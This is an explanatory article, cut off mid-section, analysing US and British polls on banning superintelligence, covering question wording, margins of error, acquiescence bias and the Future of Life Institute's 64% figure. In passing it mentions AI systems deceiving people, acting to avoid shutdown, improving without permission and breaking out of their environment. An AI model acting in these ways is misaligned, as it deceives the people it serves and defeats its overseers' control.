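# Polling on public support for controllable AI versus building superintelligence

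## The choice put to the public, and how a poll measures it

Several leading AI companies have announced that they intend to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human performance at nearly all mental tasks. Most of the campaigners who want to stop them don't oppose AI in general. They want companies to build controllable AI instead (also called tool AI), meaning systems that serve limited purposes, such as in medicine or energy, and stay under human direction. Since 2023, advocacy groups, commercial pollsters, universities and news organizations have polled the public on versions of this choice, mostly in the United States, and campaigners cite the results as a public mandate. Whether the results support that claim depends on what each poll asked, whom it asked, and what other options it offered.

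### Tools, expert-level AI and superintelligence

Expert-level AI, often called AGI (artificial general intelligence), is AI that works independently and matches skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. It falls between controllable tools and superintelligence. Some polls ask about it separately, and people seem to treat it differently.

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, reports on a survey of 2,000 American adults. Respondents read unusually long definitions before the questions, so even those who had never thought about superintelligence had a fairly vivid picture of it when they answered. They read that expert-level AI could run a scientific research project from start to finish without human guidance, diagnose patients as well as a specialist doctor, and carry out a company's multi-year business plan. "Superhuman AI",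 the survey's term for superintelligence, would make discoveries far beyond human researchers, outmaneuver human organizations and design better versions of itself. Respondents also read that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, that proponents expect enormous benefits, and that critics warn of extreme risks.

Other polls give much shorter definitions, or none. A year later, the same firm surveyed 1,000 registered voters and defined superintelligent AI as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). The AI Policy Institute, an organization that polls Americans on AI regulation, has asked about "AI systems smarter than humans" without defining the phrase. It has also asked about a temporary ban on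 systems "more powerful than those currently in existence", which would cover almost any new flagship model, superintelligent or not. So two polls can both find support for a ban while asking about quite different things.

### Why campaigners need the public

Polls matter so much in this debate partly because the campaign's main document makes public support a condition for developing superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, launched the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025, and it has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures. The statement calls for a conditional prohibition, under which nobody may develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and there is "strong public buy-in".

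The sentence doesn't specify how much buy-in is enough, how to measure it or which country's public counts. Campaign groups use polls as evidence of whether buy-in exists. In the press release for the launch, which the institute's website dates to March 2026, Hardin wrote that superintelligence "sorely lacks" public buy-in and cited a survey that the institute released alongside the Statement (*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). Other groups use polls similarly. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) collects results from many pollsters under headings such as one that says Americans "overwhelmingly reject" competition with China as a reason to leave AI unregulated.

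### Who answers

A pollster questions one or two thousand people and infers what everyone else thinks. How those people were recruited limits how accurate the inference can be.

In a probability panel, the pollster chooses the respondents, and nobody can volunteer. Courtney Kennedy, who heads survey methods at the Pew Research Center, explains in the center's *Q&A* that it picks addresses at random from a list of all US home addresses and writes to them by post. The AP-NORC Center, run jointly by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, also uses a probability panel. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports AP-NORC's September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults, who answered online or by telephone.

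In an opt-in panel, people sign themselves up, usually for small payments. The AI Policy Institute recruited the 1,007 likely voters for its June 2026 poll through a supplier of opt-in web panels and finished the interviews in two days. Opt-in samples are cheap, and research on AI opinion relies heavily on them. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of surveys from 2014 to 2023 and found that only 18% used probability samples. Another 43% recruited people online without trying to match them to the population.

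Some members of opt-in panels click through surveys as fast as they can to collect the payment. Kennedy notes that these bogus respondents tend to give positive answers, such as "yes" or "approve". That would inflate support for whatever a question proposes, whether banning superintelligence or speeding up AI. Kennedy also says that opt-in polls may come close to probability polls in measuring what all adults think on a topic, but that they do worse on young adults and rare behaviors. An opt-in poll's overall figure on AI therefore deserves more trust than its figure for voters under 35. Random recruitment doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Kennedy points to recent election polls that used probability samples but were badly weighted and missed by a wide margin.

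Pollsters then weight the responses to correct for imbalances in the sample. If women make up 60% of a sample and 51% of the population, the pollster counts each woman's answer as 0.85 of a response and each man's as about 1.2. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the report on the June poll, lists five weighting targets: gender, race and ethnicity, education, age, and vote in the 2024 presidential election. The institute also included attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who are not reading, and gave less weight to anyone who failed them. Neither step corrects the results if people who join web panels differ from everyone else in a way the five targets miss, such as how they feel about technology.

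Polls also differ in their target populations. AP-NORC interviews adults, and many political pollsters interview registered voters. A sample of "likely voters" also depends on the pollster's guess about who will vote.

### Four ways to ask

An agree/disagree item asks whether the respondent accepts a single statement. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which lists a survey's exact questions and the overall percentages for each answer, includes the statement that AI companies should not build systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over them. Respondents could agree, disagree or say they were not sure.

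This format is prone to acquiescence, in which people tend to agree with whatever statement they hear. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, a guide to questionnaire design, reports that less educated and less informed respondents do this more, and that the effect is stronger when an interviewer is present. True/false and yes/no questions have the same problem, and the title of one academic paper states its finding: *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions*. Few people know much about superintelligence, so we should expect some acquiescence in polls about it. High agreement with a sensible-sounding statement about control is therefore weak evidence of a considered view.

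A support/oppose question asks respondents whether they favor a policy. The better versions first give an argument on each side. When the AI Policy Institute asked about government safety testing of AI models, it told respondents that supporters expect testing to catch serious risks early and that critics fear it would slow American AI development. Even then, respondents judge a single proposal rather than choose between alternatives.

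A forced choice makes respondents pick between stated alternatives, and Pew Research Center recommends it over agree/disagree questions. It removes the pull toward "yes", but the result depends on the rival option. In the June 2026 poll, the same temporary ban was chosen by 63% when paired with one alternative and 21% when paired with another. Each option may also include a reason for choosing it. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters chose a careful approach, to manage potential risks, over rapid advancement, to stay ahead of countries like China.

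A question with several options can show divisions within a majority that a two-option question would miss. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave adults four options for what US companies should do about the pace of AI development. Thirty percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Together that is 77%, close to the Fox figure from nine months earlier, but most of that group preferred slowing down to stopping.

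### The margin of error

Most polls come with a margin of error, typically two to four points. For a share *p* of a random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It is widest when opinion splits evenly, at *p* = 0.5, where the formula shrinks to

margin = 0.98 / √*n*

The square root of 2,000 is about 44.7, so a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 1/44.7, or 2.2 percentage points. If the pollster repeated the survey many times, about 95 in 100 results would land within 2.2 points of the true figure. Quadrupling the sample only halves the margin, which is why few pollsters survey many more than 2,000 people.

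The formula gives a margin of error of 3.1 points for the AI Policy Institute's 1,007 voters, but the institute reports 4.2. Weighting would account for the difference. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains that weighting makes a sample more representative but also makes its results more variable, because some people's answers count for more than others'. Statisticians call this increase in variability the design effect. Solving the formula for the sample size that gives a 4.2-point margin yields (0.98/0.042)², so the weighted poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of about 540 people.

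| Poll | Sample | Margin by the formula | Reported margin | Random sample with that margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | 2,000 | 2.2 | 2.2 | about 2,000 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 | 3.1 | 4.2 | about 540 |
| AP-NORC, in Labow, September 2026 | 2,140 | 2.1 | 2.9 | about 1,140 |

Bryson Gillette also weighted its sample, but unlike the other polls, it reports exactly the margin of error that the formula gives for an unweighted sample. Its poll appears to lose the least precision, probably because the reported margin leaves out the loss from weighting. With a design effect like AP-NORC's, the true margin would be about 3 points, which changes nothing important about the headline results.

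Margins of error are much larger for small subgroups. About 300 of Bryson Gillette's respondents (15%) scored low on knowledge of AI, so the margin for that group is nearly 6 points before accounting for weighting. The formula also assumes random selection, so it holds for volunteers only if, after weighting, they behave like a random sample. PBS's *Your guide to understanding polls* notes that some opt-in polls give no margin.

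### What the margin leaves out

The margin of error covers sampling error, the chance variation in who ends up in the sample, but not the effects of question wording. Fox News notes with its polls that question wording and order can also influence results. These effects can be far larger than the margin of error. In January 2003, according to Pew Research Center, 68% of Americans favored military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule. Support was 25 points lower, at 43%, when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties, even though people already knew that wars kill soldiers.

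Pollsters can measure such effects with a split-sample experiment, in which they give randomly chosen groups different wordings. They can test question order the same way. In a December 2008 Pew poll, 88% of Americans who had just answered a question about President Bush said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 78% of those who had not.

The Iraq result also shows how a single added consideration can change a weakly held opinion. Opinions on superintelligence are likely to be at least as weak. Bryson Gillette described Americans' knowledge of AI as "broad, but not deep", and just under half of its respondents correctly judged whether AI can already deceive people. These opinions are still real, and people can be sensibly cautious without being well informed. But the percentages may change after an advertising campaign, or if the question mentions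 cures for disease.

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with others, especially when they vote. Many people would like to stop changing the clocks twice a year, for example, but hardly anyone chooses a senator on that basis. Listing an issue in a poll question makes it look more salient than it is. After the 2008 election, 58% of voters chose the economy from Pew's list as the issue that had mattered most to their vote, but only 35% named it when they answered in their own words. If that happens with the economy during a financial crisis, a poll that mentions superintelligence is a poor measure of how often voters think of it unprompted.

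### Four claims that headlines merge

Coverage of these polls tends to treat four different claims as one. One is that people are worried. The September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll found 73% of adults very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, which measures fear rather than support for any policy. Another is that people want rules. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development. Someone could support such standards and still look forward to superintelligence.

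The remaining two are about superintelligence itself: that people want it banned until it is safe, and that people want it never built. The first is the Statement's position. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), its summary of the survey released with the Statement, gives a combined figure of 64% for both views. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* separates them: 34% would allow superhuman AI only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe, and 30% would never allow it. The press release described the whole 64% as holding the view that nobody should develop it until scientists agree that it is safe. That figure is a fair count of people who would not build it now, but it is nearly double the 34% who would accept it once scientists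 were satisfied.

Some poll questions don't distinguish people who oppose building superintelligence for now from people who oppose ever building it. Mousicos reports that 58% of registered voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI, and that figure includes both groups in unknown proportions.

The loosest version came from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, whom Hardin quotes as saying that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure appears to include everyone except the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible. If so, it also covers people who were not sure and the roughly one in ten who were content for companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes.

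## Polls that ask about banning smarter-than-human AI

The simplest way to poll people on superintelligence is to ask whether they support a single proposal. Two American surveys from 2023 each found 63% in favor of preventing or banning AI that surpasses humans, and a British survey from January 2025 found 60%. The majorities are fairly consistent, but they reflect first reactions to a proposal presented without alternatives or drawbacks.

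### The AI Policy Institute's polls of 2023

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which advocates a cautious approach to AI, launched in the summer of 2023 with a poll of 1,001 voters. YouGov, a commercial online pollster, ran it from July 18 to 21, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. The most widely repeated result, from AIPI's press release *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, was that 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development down and 8% preferred to speed it up.

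The poll included several versions of this question. Their wording appears in *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of polls that the research group AI Impacts updated until January 2024.

| Wording, July 2023 | For | Against | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We should go slowly and deliberately", against "We should speed up development" (after brief arguments) | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| "We should slow down the development and deployment of artificial intelligence", against developing and deploying it "more quickly" | 72% | 12% | 16% |
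| Stopping AI progress, or slowing it significantly, "would be a good thing" | 62% | 26% | 12% |
| "A legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" | 49% | 25% | 26% |

The share of voters who favor speeding up is 12% in the list and 8% in the press release. The difference hardly matters, because even at 12%, six voters favor slowing down for every one who favors speeding up. Neither of the questions about speed offered "about the same pace" as an answer. When the polling firm Public First included it as an option that March, 39% chose it.

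Support falls as the proposals get more concrete. Going slowly and deliberately sounds sensible in almost any context, while a legal pause is a policy that someone would have to enforce. Opposition to the pause was no higher than opposition to the general idea of stopping or slowing AI, but the share of people who took neither side rose from 12% to 26%. Many voters who liked the general idea seem to have become unsure about a law rather than opposed to it.

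YouGov ran another poll for the institute from September 2 to 6, with 1,118 voters and a margin of error of 3.2 points. It produced the widely repeated figure that 63% of Americans want regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. The institute gave this result to Vox as an exclusive, according to *A recent poll reveals that 63% of Americans believe AI regulation should …*, an article on the site Multiplatform.AI. The institute's announcement of the poll, *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, omits the figure. It leads with the 73% who would hold AI companies liable for harm, and also reports that 67% thought the power of AI models should be restricted.

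Preventing superintelligence altogether drew 14 points more support in September than a legally enforced pause on research had drawn in July, even though prevention is the more drastic aim. One plausible reason is that the September question was about what regulation should aim for, and people can share an aim without accepting any particular law that serves it. Another is that a pause on "advanced" research might sound like a threat to products people already use, whereas superintelligence does not exist, so hardly anyone would miss it.

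A poll by Public First fits the second explanation. In March 2023 it asked Americans about "Banning new research into AI", and 24% called this a good idea and 48% a bad one, according to AI Impacts. So asking about a single proposal does not always produce a majority for a ban. AI Impacts reviewed some 28 surveys from that year in *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) and concluded that most people supported a pause on some AI development but not a ban on AI. A majority opposed superintelligence while a plurality wanted AI research to continue.

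### The AIMS survey

The Sentience Institute, which studies how people regard the minds and moral standing of AI systems, asked about a ban more directly in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The institute surveyed roughly 1,200 American adults in each of three waves, one in 2021 and two in 2023, and weighted the answers to match the census. In one of the 2023 waves, a supplement on AI safety, 63% supported banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans.

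The institute asked respondents when they expected AGI and superintelligence to arrive, and deliberately left both terms undefined to learn how people understood them on their own. The median forecasts were two years for AGI and five years for superintelligence. Many people who supported the ban in 2023 therefore probably had in mind something they expected within the decade, even if their idea of it was vague.

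The survey also asked about other bans:

| Ban on developing | Support, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Robot-human hybrids | 72% |
| AI-enhanced humans | 71% |
| Sentience in robots or AIs | 70% |
| Data centers large enough to train smarter-than-human AI | 64% |
| General AI that is smarter than humans | 63% |

The ban on smarter-than-human AI is the least popular of the five. Americans were more willing to ban "AI-enhanced humans", a phrase that could cover someone wearing a hearing aid that uses AI. The Sentience Institute suggests that respondents were thinking of science fiction rather than hearing aids, and it warns that support for such bans may reflect a general sense that all advanced AI is risky. That seems right, because if around 70% would ban almost any futuristic technology that combines machines with minds, then 63% support for banning superintelligence doesn't show that people see it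 as a special danger.

Still, respondents did not endorse everything in the survey. Only 43% supported welfare standards for robots and AIs, and 53% supported campaigns against exploiting them. Support for the bans was higher, so a habit of agreeing does not fully explain it.

When asked about the pace of AI development, 49% of respondents answered "too fast", 30% thought it was fine, 19% were uncertain and 2.5% answered "too slow". Support for the ban was 14 points higher than the share who answered "too fast", so some of its supporters evidently didn't object to the pace at the time. These views can be consistent, because someone can be content with the current pace and still want development to stop before AI becomes smarter than people.

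### How much of the support is yes-saying

AIMS contains one of the few direct tests of acquiescence on this subject. It found 71% support for government regulation that slows AI development, but when it asked instead whether people opposed such regulation, 37% said they did. Those figures add up to 108%, so some people must have agreed with whichever version they got.

A simple model gives an idea of how many. Suppose that a share *a* of respondents agree with anything, and that everyone else is sincerely for or against. The yes-sayers count toward both figures and everyone else counts toward only one, so

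71% + 37% = 100% + *a*

and *a* is 8%. If the same 8% also agreed to the ban on smarter-than-human AI, they account for 8 of its 63 points. The remaining 55 points come from 92% of the sample, which means that about 60% of sincere respondents supported the ban.

The model assumes that every sincere respondent has an opinion, which inflates its estimate of sincere support for the ban. If a fifth of them have no opinion, close to the 19% who were uncertain about the pace of development, the same calculation requires 23% yes-sayers, and sincere support drops to 52%. With slightly more undecided people, it would fall below half, although supporters would still clearly outnumber opponents. These estimates are not precise corrections, since people may agree more readily with some statements than with others. They suggest that acquiescence can turn a narrow lead into a comfortable majority, but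 probably can't create the lead.

### Britain

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, commissioned YouGov to survey 2,344 British adults online on January 16 and 17, 2025. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 2 points before weighting. According to ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), 60% supported prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans. On two related questions about specific abilities, 63% supported prohibiting AI that can recursively self-improve (repeatedly design better versions of itself), and 75% supported prohibiting AI that can break out of its environment (the computer system its operators confine it to).

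ControlAI also reports support for the rest of its program:

- 87% for a safety regime for AI development
- 82% for mandatory testing of advanced models by the government's AI Safety Institute
- 82% for legal frameworks that hold companies accountable for AI-related harm
- 76% for monitoring large computing clusters
- 71% for a licensing regime

Each of these had more support than the ban on smarter-than-human AI, as did halting the quick development of superintelligence, which 73% favored. When TIME magazine reported the poll, one version of its headline was "Brits Want to Ban 'Smarter Than Human' AI". *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025), the headline on the article itself, describes the results better. The British respondents supported a ban, but they supported testing, liability and supervision more.

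Support for banning AI that escapes was 15 points higher than support for banning AI that is smarter than humans. Because the same people answered both items in the same format, at least 15% of the sample wanted to ban the first but did not endorse banning the second. Some respondents apparently distinguished escape, which is bad by definition, from greater intelligence, which might be useful. Campaigners, by contrast, often argue that the two cases amount to the same thing because superintelligence would be uncontrollable.

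ControlAI calls the results a "public mandate" for targeted regulation. This reasonably describes where opinion leaned on its softer proposals, though respondents were not asked to consider the rules' drawbacks. The 60% support for the prohibition is similar to the majorities in American polls and is subject to the same doubts.

### Changes since 2023

A question with one proposal is easy to repeat word for word, so the format should be good at tracking opinion over time. YouGov did this with a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. AI Impacts records support of 58% in April 2023, 56% in June and 58% in August, while opposition went from 23% to 20% to 19%. That is a steady result across five months in which AI was constantly in the news. (An earlier YouGov poll that April had found 69%, but its respondents had just read a message in favor of the pause.)

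There is less polling evidence on superintelligence. Dreksler and colleagues name the lack of high-quality tracking studies as one of the main gaps in research on AI opinion. In 2023, for example, pollsters kept rewording their questions, so Dreksler and colleagues could hardly have drawn a trend from the results.

The AI Policy Institute did repeat its item on whether it would be good if AI progress was stopped or significantly slowed. It asked 1,053 people on May 3, most likely in 2024, since AIPI still weighted the sample by the 2020 election. Agreement was 50%, compared with 62% in July 2023, and disagreement rose from 26% to 33%. To judge whether such a change could be chance, one combines the margins of error of the two polls:

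√(3.3² + 4.9²) ≈ 5.9 points

A fall of 12 points is twice that, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. A change in the pool of respondents is a more likely explanation, since YouGov supplied the 2023 sample and other web panels supplied the later one. Distrust of technology executives also fell, from 82% to 73%, but the share who said they felt afraid of AI barely changed, from 55% to 53%. The later sample also had a surprisingly large partisan split, with 76% of Republicans and 43% of Democrats agreeing that a stop or slowdown would be good. The fall is therefore weak evidence that Americans had warmed to AI.

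AIMS has continued as well, and the institute's report on the 2024 wave covers trends from 2021 onward. The Sentience Institute reports that support for banning artificial sentience rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023. With about 1,200 people in each wave, the margin of error on the difference is 4 points even before weighting, so the rise is barely distinguishable from no change. The 62% is also lower than the 70% in the table above, probably because the two figures come from different waves in 2023. An 8-point gap between surveys by the same institute in the same year is a reason for caution about the rise.

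In the AI Policy Institute's most recent poll item on smarter-than-human AI, from June 2026, 82% of likely voters agreed that companies should not build such systems until they can demonstrate control over them, 8% disagreed and 10% were unsure. Agreement was nearly the same among Democrats (84%) and Republicans (83%). The 82% is not directly comparable with the 63% from September 2023, because the 2023 question was about preventing superintelligence, while the 2026 statement would permit it once companies could show that they controlled it. Even an enthusiast could agree with the 2026 statement if they expected companies to meet that condition.

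The item's position in the questionnaire may also have raised support for it. The AI Policy Institute had just asked voters whether they agreed that "there is a serious risk of losing control" of powerful AI and that Congress should address it. That statement combines a factual claim with a demand, and 84% agreed with it. Those voters would have found it awkward to reject the next statement, about demonstrating control.

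Before 2023, the public was much less decided. In a 2018 survey by the research center GovAI, listed by AI Impacts, 31% supported developing machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human, and 27% opposed it. That description is closer to expert-level AI than to superintelligence, so the results are not strictly comparable. They do show that most Americans did not always oppose a very advanced technology when asked about it without being offered an alternative. Opinion probably hardened after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, though no series of polls with constant wording demonstrates this.

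The 63% figures are best read as early measurements of public opinion. More recent polling points in the same direction, including a separate Public First survey in which 23% of Americans thought that trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea. In that survey, 44% had not known that leading AI laboratories were trying to create one.

### Costs and alternatives

These polls best establish which way people lean when they first hear the idea. In every survey that asked the public about a ban on smarter-than-human AI by itself, more people supported it than opposed it, and this held across two countries and several sponsors. Comparisons between items in the same survey are also fairly reliable, because a general tendency to agree raises support for all of them. The ban's low rank in both AIMS and the ControlAI poll therefore deserves more attention than its exact percentage.

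Agreement is much weaker evidence that people would accept the downsides of a ban. None of the items quoted above mentions slower medical research, lost investment or the possibility that another country builds superintelligence anyway. The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll gives some idea of how much leaving out counterarguments matters. Support ranged from 55% to 70% for six of its proposals that came with arguments for and against, while agreement ranged from 82% to 86% for three statements about controlling AI that came with no counterargument.

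Government safety testing, one of the six proposals, drew 59% support, 23 points less than the statement that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can control it. Testing is a far milder measure than forbidding companies to build a system, since those that pass can carry on. It's hard to believe that voters prefer the more drastic measure by that margin. Many probably hesitated over testing because they had just read the critics' case against it. The six proposals differ from the three statements in content as well as format, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of format, but the ordering makes little sense without some such effect.

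In the same poll, 56% of people were somewhat or mostly concerned about AI overall, 19% were neutral and 18% were excited. Since 82% agreed with the statement on smarter-than-human AI, at least a quarter of the sample agreed without being more concerned than excited. A campaigner could fairly take this as a sign of broad support, because even people who like AI want it under control, but it also means that the statement is very easy to agree with.

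A question that offers only one proposal also cannot show what people would choose from several. Someone who supports a ban may want a ban in particular, or may want something done and have no other option to choose.

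## The Future of Life Institute's surveys on superhuman AI

Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which released the results with the Statement on Superintelligence. The firm asked how the development of advanced AI should proceed, with options ranging from "never" to "as quickly as possible". The most widely quoted result is that 64% would not build superhuman AI now. The same respondents called most of its benefits good reasons to build it, and many of them supported policies that conflict with one another.

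### What respondents did before the main question

Bryson Gillette contacted people by text message and through a panel between September 29 and October 5, 2025. The firm describes them all as randomly selected, though a random draw from a panel represents only the panel's members.

The firm presents its results in this order: what people know about AI, how they rate its benefits and risks, what they expect to happen, who should make the decisions, and how development should proceed. It confirms that respondents read a description of each kind of AI before rating the benefits and risks, but it doesn't print the questionnaire, so the rest of the question order is a guess. If the interviews followed the order of the report, people took a 16-item quiz, read two descriptions, rated 13 benefits and 12 risks, and made several forecasts before they reached the question behind the 64%. By then they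 had probably thought about superintelligence for longer than most Americans have. Their answers may be more considered as a result, but they are a worse guide to what people would say without preparation.

The quiz listed 16 abilities and asked whether AI already has each one and, if not, when it will, if ever. Most people knew that AI can recommend products and translate, and that it cannot feel genuine emotions or run a successful company. Fewer than half knew that it can deceive people or act to avoid being shut down. The firm rated the 24% who got at least 12 answers right as having high knowledge, the 61% with 8 to 11 as moderate, and the remaining 15% as low.

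In the descriptions, respondents read that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were working on expert-level AI, and that Meta and OpenAI had said they intended to build superhuman AI. Both descriptions ended with a sentence for each side, but the wording changed from "many benefits" and "significant risks" for expert-level AI to "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks" for superhuman AI. Those adjectives may account for some of the difference in people's answers about the two.

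Bryson Gillette found that few respondents expected superhuman AI to follow quickly after expert-level AI, although the description they had read suggested that it might.

### Good reasons to build it and good reasons not to

Respondents then rated each benefit as a good or bad reason to develop the technology, and each risk as a good or bad reason not to.

| Share calling it a good reason | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
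|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated benefit | 83% (curing diseases) | 67% (solving all major scientific challenges) |
| Lowest-rated benefit | 57% (new institutions for cooperation) | 53% (expanding human capabilities and consciousness) |
| Average of all benefits | 68% | 60% |
| Highest-rated risk | 64% (systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways) | 66% (loss of control; human extinction) |
| Lowest-rated risk | 59% (systems improving without permission) | 61% (transformation of society and values) |
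| Average of all risks | 62% | 65% |

Every benefit and every risk got a majority. These results are compatible because a person can see good reasons both for and against building AI, but the ratings can't show whether respondents think the benefits outweigh the risks. For expert-level AI, the benefits scored higher on average than the risks, and most respondents still didn't want it built under current conditions.

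The two lists also name different benefits. The list for expert-level AI included curing diseases, while the closest item for superhuman AI was "ending disease, aging, and death", which 58% called a good reason to build it. Some people who want a cure for cancer presumably don't want to end death, so the 25-point drop doesn't only reflect views of superhuman AI.

Some 23% of respondents called the potential extinction of humanity a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI. Many of them probably saw the word "extinction", missed the double negative and answered that extinction is bad. It's hard to believe that nearly a quarter of Americans consider extinction a poor objection. Between 20% and 25% chose "bad" for each of the 12 risks, about what we'd expect if a fixed share of people misread the scale. If so, the survey understates how seriously people take the risks.

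The Future of Life Institute says in its summary that respondents cited "replacement" and "extinction" as top reasons not to develop advanced AI. But five of the six risks of superhuman AI scored between 64% and 66%, a spread within the survey's margin of error, so the results don't support much emphasis on those two.

### What respondents expected to happen

Many people oppose the development of advanced AI but expect it to happen. Three-quarters of respondents thought someone would develop expert-level AI, and 67% thought the same of superhuman AI. Roughly half expected expert-level AI within two years and superhuman AI within five. Half also expected companies to develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards.

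Half of respondents thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". That condition accounts for much of this result, since almost any powerful technology sounds dangerous without proper safeguards. If respondents saw this question before the ones about regulation, as in the report, they had also just been reminded of safeguards when asked whether they wanted them.

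### Support for several policies at once

Bryson Gillette asked respondents to rate several approaches to developing advanced AI separately, so they could support more than one. "Slow, heavily regulated" development had the most support, with 73% in favor and 12% against. About as many supported regulating AI like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release. An immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe had 64% support. Regulation "like software" ranked above the pause, although software companies generally don't need approval before releasing a product.

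Slow development and an immediate pause are different policies, yet many people supported both. The smallest possible overlap is

73% + 64% − 100% = 37%

so at least 37% of respondents wanted advanced AI to proceed slowly and also to stop at once. Some may have meant a pause now and slow development later. Others probably wanted more caution of any kind and said yes to each version of it.

Support for unrestricted development was high among daily AI users (39%), people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert (46%) and people who work in AI or machine learning (52%). It was also 39% in the low-knowledge group, which had less obvious reasons for it and whose two most popular approaches were heavy regulation and an immediate pause. Some people in that group were probably agreeing with whatever they read.

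These figures undercut one of the institute's highlights, that only 5% of adults support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". The 5% is the share who, in another question, wanted development as quickly as possible. Low scorers who supported unrestricted development make up about 6% of the whole sample (39% of 15%), before counting any supporters among the other 85%. The 5% also leaves out people who chose development "through normal business processes", which was arguably closer to the status quo in late 2025.

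### What the 64% adds up

The question on how development should proceed is the best in the survey because respondents could give only one answer for each kind of AI. Bryson Gillette used the answers to classify respondents as "not bought in" to development under current conditions, "bought in", or "ambiguous".

| How should it proceed? | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
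| Only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 40% | 34% |
| **Not bought in** | **57%** | **64%** |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Through normal business processes | about 12% | about 11% |
| As quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |
| **Bought in** | **17%** | **16%** |

(The firm's executive summary puts the share who are bought in to expert-level AI at just under one in ten, but its tables give 17%.)

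The 30% and the 34% both want superhuman AI prohibited today, when nobody has confirmed that it can be controlled. If somebody did confirm it, the 34% would allow it to go ahead, but the 30% would still want it banned. A politician therefore couldn't fully satisfy both groups by promising either a permanent ban or a conditional one.

The same table supports an opposite headline. Half of adults would allow superhuman AI once it was confirmed safe, counting the 34% who would accept it after confirmation and the 16% who accept it now. Adding the ambiguous group, who would presumably also accept it once it was confirmed safe, brings the figure to 66%. "Two-thirds of Americans would allow superhuman AI once it is confirmed safe" is about as fair a summary as "two-thirds don't want it until it is confirmed safe", but it suggests much more public support.

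How hard the condition is to meet also depends on who must confirm that superhuman AI is safe. The institute's summary refers to "scientific agreement" on safety, which matches its Statement, but the answer that 34% chose mentions neither scientists nor public support. When Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, international scientific organizations came first overall, but the low-knowledge group put technology companies first. Someone who trusts the companies might accept their own safety tests as confirmation, which would make the condition fairly easy to meet.

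Reports of the 64% figure differ in how clearly they separate the 30% of respondents who said superintelligence should never be developed from those who would wait for proof that it is safe. Fortune (2025) reported that 64% agreed superintelligence "shouldn't be developed until it's provably safe and controllable", which wrongly implies that the 30% would accept it once that was proven. The AI Safety Newsletter wrote that about two in three think it shouldn't be created, "at least until" it is proven safe and controllable, and the words "at least" make the sentence accurate for both groups. The institute itself wrote of a strong consensus that superhuman AI should wait for scientific agreement "(64%), or should never be developed at all", so a reader could easily think the 64% excludes the people who said never, when they make up nearly half of it.

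From expert-level to superhuman AI, the share of respondents answering "never" rose from 17% to 30%, while the share answering "only after confirming" fell from 40% to 34%. Greater capability therefore mainly hardened existing opposition. According to Bryson Gillette, 18% of the people who were not bought in to superhuman AI were ambiguous or bought in on expert-level AI, so about 12% of all adults opposed only superhuman AI. Most opponents of superhuman AI also opposed AI that can do the work of a skilled human expert.

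### Do people who know more oppose it more?

Among high scorers on the quiz, 72% were not bought in to superhuman AI, compared with 64% of moderate scorers and 49% of low scorers. The 23-point gap between the high and low groups exceeds its margin of error, which is about 7 points before weighting. The institute concludes that people who know more about AI see both its upsides and its downsides and "demand tighter safeguards".

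There are three reasons to doubt that knowledge itself is what makes people more opposed.

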